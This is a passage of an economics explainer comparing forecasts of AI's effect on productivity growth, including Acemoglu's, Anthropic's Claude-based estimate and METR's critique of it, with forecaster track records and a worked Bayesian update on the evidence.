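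The 23% is the weakest input because it comes from research on computer vision, which companies have to fit to each workplace, whereas a chatbot works for almost anyone who opens an account. Surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming suggest that 4.6% is already too low. By mid-2026, American workers were using AI for work that would otherwise have taken 8.5% of all hours. But the same workers said AI cut the time by 26%, close to Acemoglu's 27%. Putting 8.5% into the formula raises the gain to about 1.2%, even if AI use grows no further.

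### Anthropic's 17%

In Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory sampled 100,000 chats from the company's website. They had Claude estimate, for each chat, how long the task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the person with AI. By these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without AI, and AI cut the time by about 80%.

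Tamkin and McCrory matched the chats to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation and weighted each task by the wages that employers pay for it. They assumed no gain on tasks absent from the chats. METR summarises the calculation as follows: people regularly use Claude for about 11% of tasks by wages, and 0.11 times the natural logarithm of 5 gives a labour productivity gain of roughly 17%. Tamkin and McCrory assume that every firm adopts AI within ten years, so the gain adds about 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth. Software developers account for 19% of that increase. Multiplying the 1.8 points by labour's share of income, 0.64, gives extra TFP growth of about 1.1 points a year.

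With both forecasts expressed as TFP, the reasons for the gap are easy to see:

| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI improves | 4.6% | 11% | 2.4 |
| Gain on that work | 27% | 161% | 6.0 |
| Labour's share | 0.535 | 0.64 | 1.2 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 11.3% | 17 |

The gain on each task matters most. Part of that sixfold difference comes from the formula. A saving of 80% is only three times as large as one of 27%, but using the logarithm doubles the gap. The forecasts therefore differ partly because they assume different responses to much cheaper work, which neither the chats nor the experiments measured.

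Tamkin and McCrory checked some of Claude's time estimates by giving it the titles and descriptions of 1,000 software jobs with known completion times. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. Claude tended to guess too high for short jobs and too low for long ones. The result is respectable, but it covers only software, and only how long work takes by hand, not the time people spend checking or rewriting an answer after they close the chat. In one example, teachers spent 11 minutes on curriculum work that Claude estimated would take 4.5 hours by hand. Few teachers would use such a curriculum without reading it carefully, and the chat log doesn't include that time.

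### METR's objection

METR raises a different problem. The government list groups many pieces of work under one heading, such as preparing memos, invoices and reports. People send Claude the pieces it does fastest, and Tamkin and McCrory apply the speed-up from those pieces to the whole group.

Suppose an office worker spends ten hours a week on documents. Two hours go on routine memos, which the worker can write five times faster with Claude. The other eight go on documents that depend on figures from colleagues, and the worker doesn't use Claude to write those. The worker saves 1.6 hours a week, but Anthropic's method would give an estimate of eight.

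If the chats represented a fifth of the work in every group, AI would speed up 2.2% of all work instead of 11%. The gain over the decade would fall from about 17% to 3.5%, or 0.35 percentage points a year. The one-fifth figure is hypothetical, and METR doesn't estimate the true fraction. It notes only that a very high speed-up on the observed chats could come with a very small gain in value. Without this problem, METR would expect the method to understate the gain, because the method weights tasks by how people divided their time before AI.

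The workers' surveys support the objection. They cover a similar share of work, 8.5% compared with 11%, but the reported saving is 26% rather than 80%. Part of the difference may be that workers use other tools, or use them badly, and both could improve.

Tamkin and McCrory also hold AI's abilities fixed at their 2025 level for ten years, which they consider unlikely. Their forecast could therefore overstate the gains from 2025's AI while understating the gains from the AI available by 2035. If AI helped with 22% of work but cut the time that work takes by only 27%, as Acemoglu assumed, labour productivity would rise by about 7% over the decade, or 0.7 percentage points a year.

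### Forecasts in between, and above

MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's forecast with one that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made the same year. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and got a median estimate of 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year, ten times Acemoglu's. AI would have to help with 47% of all tasks, instead of Acemoglu's 4.6%, to produce that much growth with his 14% cost saving.

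In *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2026), Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues lowered Anthropic's estimate of the gain from 1.8 points a year to about 1.0 by allowing for tasks that Claude fails to complete, according to Gend's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*. They also tried different assumptions about bottlenecks. But METR points out that they still apply one speed-up to each whole group of tasks, so the revision doesn't answer METR's objection.

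The next table shows the forecasts converted to the same measure, using Anthropic's value of 0.64 for labour's share. The OECD estimate is by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024).

| Forecast | Extra labour productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.1 |
| OECD economists | 0.4–0.9 |
| Appel and colleagues | 1.0 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, original estimate | 1.8 |

Some people in the AI industry expect far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could push economic growth to 10–15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, call themselves extremely bullish on AI but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, and note that Anthropic's economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario. Anthropic's original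 estimate, the highest in the table, would also raise US growth to about 4–5% a year, from its usual 2–3%.

Carl Benedikt Frey's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) is at the other end. Frey thinks we would be fortunate if AI matched even the short boom of the late 1990s, because AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. That boom added about 1.3 points a year to growth in output per hour, so almost any forecast in the table is compatible with expecting less from AI than from the computer revolution.

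### How well forecasters have done

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever these leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

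| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd's forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
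| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?*

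Forecasts for a single year have been better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%. The one bad miss was a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low. Todd partly explains why longer forecasts did worse. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and a forecaster who predicted a rate between the old trend and the new one fell further behind each year.

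None of this shows that productivity forecasts were also too low. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none, though that is an easy prediction to get right over 18 months. Still, people who underestimated AI's abilities but were right about GDP must have overestimated how closely GDP follows those abilities, at least in the short run.

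The inputs to Hulten's theorem are the share of work that AI helps with and the saving on that work, not benchmark scores. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026, the best FrontierMath score rose from 40% to 94%. Over roughly the same period, the share of working hours that Americans said AI saved them rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. Of Todd's four comparisons in the table, the share of tasks done with AI's help is the closest to one of the theorem's inputs. It was about two-fifths higher than forecasters predicted, which would raise a forecast of 0.5 points a year to 0.7.

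Some of AI companies' revenue comes from customers who are experimenting or trying to climb a leaderboard. Revenue still gives a rough idea of scale, because firms won't keep paying indefinitely for tools that are worth less than they cost. Revenue of $100 billion would be less than 0.1% of world output, which is roughly $120 trillion. If customers got $5 of value for every dollar they spent, they would be $400 billion better off, or about 0.3% of world output. Forecasters can't tell from revenue growth alone whether customers get $5 of value per dollar or $1.

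### The Gordon–Brynjolfsson bet

The best-known forecast that can eventually be scored is a bet between Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson. According to McAfee (2026), *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if American output per hour in private nonfarm business grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon bet against this, noting that growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. The stake is $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace (*Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, 2025) that it is "more of a reputational bet".

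Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet with Gordon. Output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, and by 2.1% over the latest year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Gordon wins only if growth averages less than about 1% a year over the remaining 13 quarters.

That makes the bet a poor test of AI. Even if AI added nothing and growth fell back to 1.4%, the average for the decade before 2025, Brynjolfsson would still have a 70–75% chance of winning, because annual growth varies so much. Much of his lead also comes from years when hardly anybody used generative AI. *The coming productivity growth* (2021) reports that even Gordon expected a small boost from the pandemic, which pushed companies to digitise and reorganise faster. Daniel Rock, Brynjolfsson's co-author on the J-curve, thinks that any effect of AI in today's statistics comes from the machine learning of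 the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to show up.

Brynjolfsson has not claimed that he has been proven right. McAfee, who founded the AI consultancy Workhelix with Brynjolfsson and Rock, made a stronger claim in the article's title but admitted in the subtitle that it should have read "probably here".

### Updating on three pieces of evidence

A forecaster can use evidence without settling these arguments, by asking how likely each piece would be under each view of the future. The numbers below are illustrative. They use three hypotheses about what AI adds to annual growth in US output per hour, on top of 1.4% without it:

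- **Small and lasting:** 0.2 points a year through 2035.
- **Large but delayed:** 0.2 points a year until the end of 2028, then 1.5.
- **Large and already present:** 1.5 points a year since the start of 2025.

The evidence is one experiment, one survey and one year of national data. Each entry is the chance of seeing that result if the hypothesis is true.

| Evidence | Small and lasting | Large but delayed | Large and already present |
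|---|---|---|---|
| A randomised trial finds that AI raises output by about a quarter on one kind of task | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Nine in ten executives report no effect on productivity over three years | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Output per hour grows by about 2.1% in a year | 26% | 26% | 24% |

The trial result is likely under every hypothesis, because AI can help a lot with one task while adding very little to the whole economy. The survey counts against a large current effect, but not decisively. At 1.5 points a year, the total gain by early 2026 would be about 2%, and one firm in ten could account for all of it. The figures for national data are the chance that growth falls within half a point of 2.1%, given the usual noise.

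Suppose the forecaster starts with 50% on small and lasting, 30% on large but delayed and 20% on large and already present. Multiplying each figure by the trial's entry for it in the table gives 40, 27 and 19. These add up to 86, and dividing each by 86 gives new probabilities of about 47%, 31% and 22%. The same method applies to the survey and the national data.

| Probability | Small and lasting | Large but delayed | Large and already present |
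|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After the trial | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| After the survey | 52% | 35% | 12% |
| After the year of national data | 53% | 36% | 12% |

The survey accounts for nearly all of the change in the forecast, cutting the chance of a large present effect almost in half. The year of national data changes almost nothing. The odds between a small effect and a delayed one have barely moved, from 1.7 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. Both hypotheses predict good trials, unimpressed executives and ordinary national growth in 2026, so more evidence of these kinds won't distinguish them.

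The forecast depends on which national productivity series is used. If output per hour had grown by 2.7%, as Brynjolfsson first estimated for 2025, the chance of a large present effect would have ended at 16% instead of 12%. Frey prefers a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of running people and machines harder. By that measure, labour productivity grew just 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025, which would lower the chance to about 4% if the adjusted series has the same noise and baseline as the official one. Frey compares the 0.2% with an annualised rate of 1.8% for a single quarter, but the official figure for the same full year was 2.5%. The adjustment therefore removes more than two percentage points, and a forecaster should check how reliable it is before using it.

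Forecasters can also go wrong by treating similar evidence as independent. A forecaster who did this with five similar trials would raise their estimate of the chance of a large present effect from 20% to 31% from those trials alone. But if AI does well on a task in one trial, it will probably do well on a similar task in the next, whatever is happening to the economy, so five trials of coding assistants provide little more evidence than one.

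The J-curve test that compares firms by how long they have used AI would separate a small effect from a delayed one. Suppose the chance of finding early adopters ahead is 20% if the effect is small, 60% if it is large but delayed, and 70% if it is already large. Finding such a lead would then raise the probability of a large delayed effect from 36% to 53%. If researchers looked properly and found no lead, that probability would fall to 24%, and the probability of a small effect would rise to 70%. The 4% gain that Aldasoro and colleagues estimate for European adopters is a step towards this test, but it doesn't show whether the gain grows the longer firms use AI.

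The forecaster gets a single number by averaging the three hypotheses' predictions for 2026–2035, which are 0.2, 1.1 and 1.5 points a year, weighted by probability. After all three pieces of evidence, the average is about 0.7 points a year. It would rise to 0.9 if early adopters turned out to be ahead and fall to 0.5 if they did not. None of the hypotheses predicts 0.7, and the most likely one predicts 0.2, so a forecaster who publishes the average should publish the probabilities beside it.
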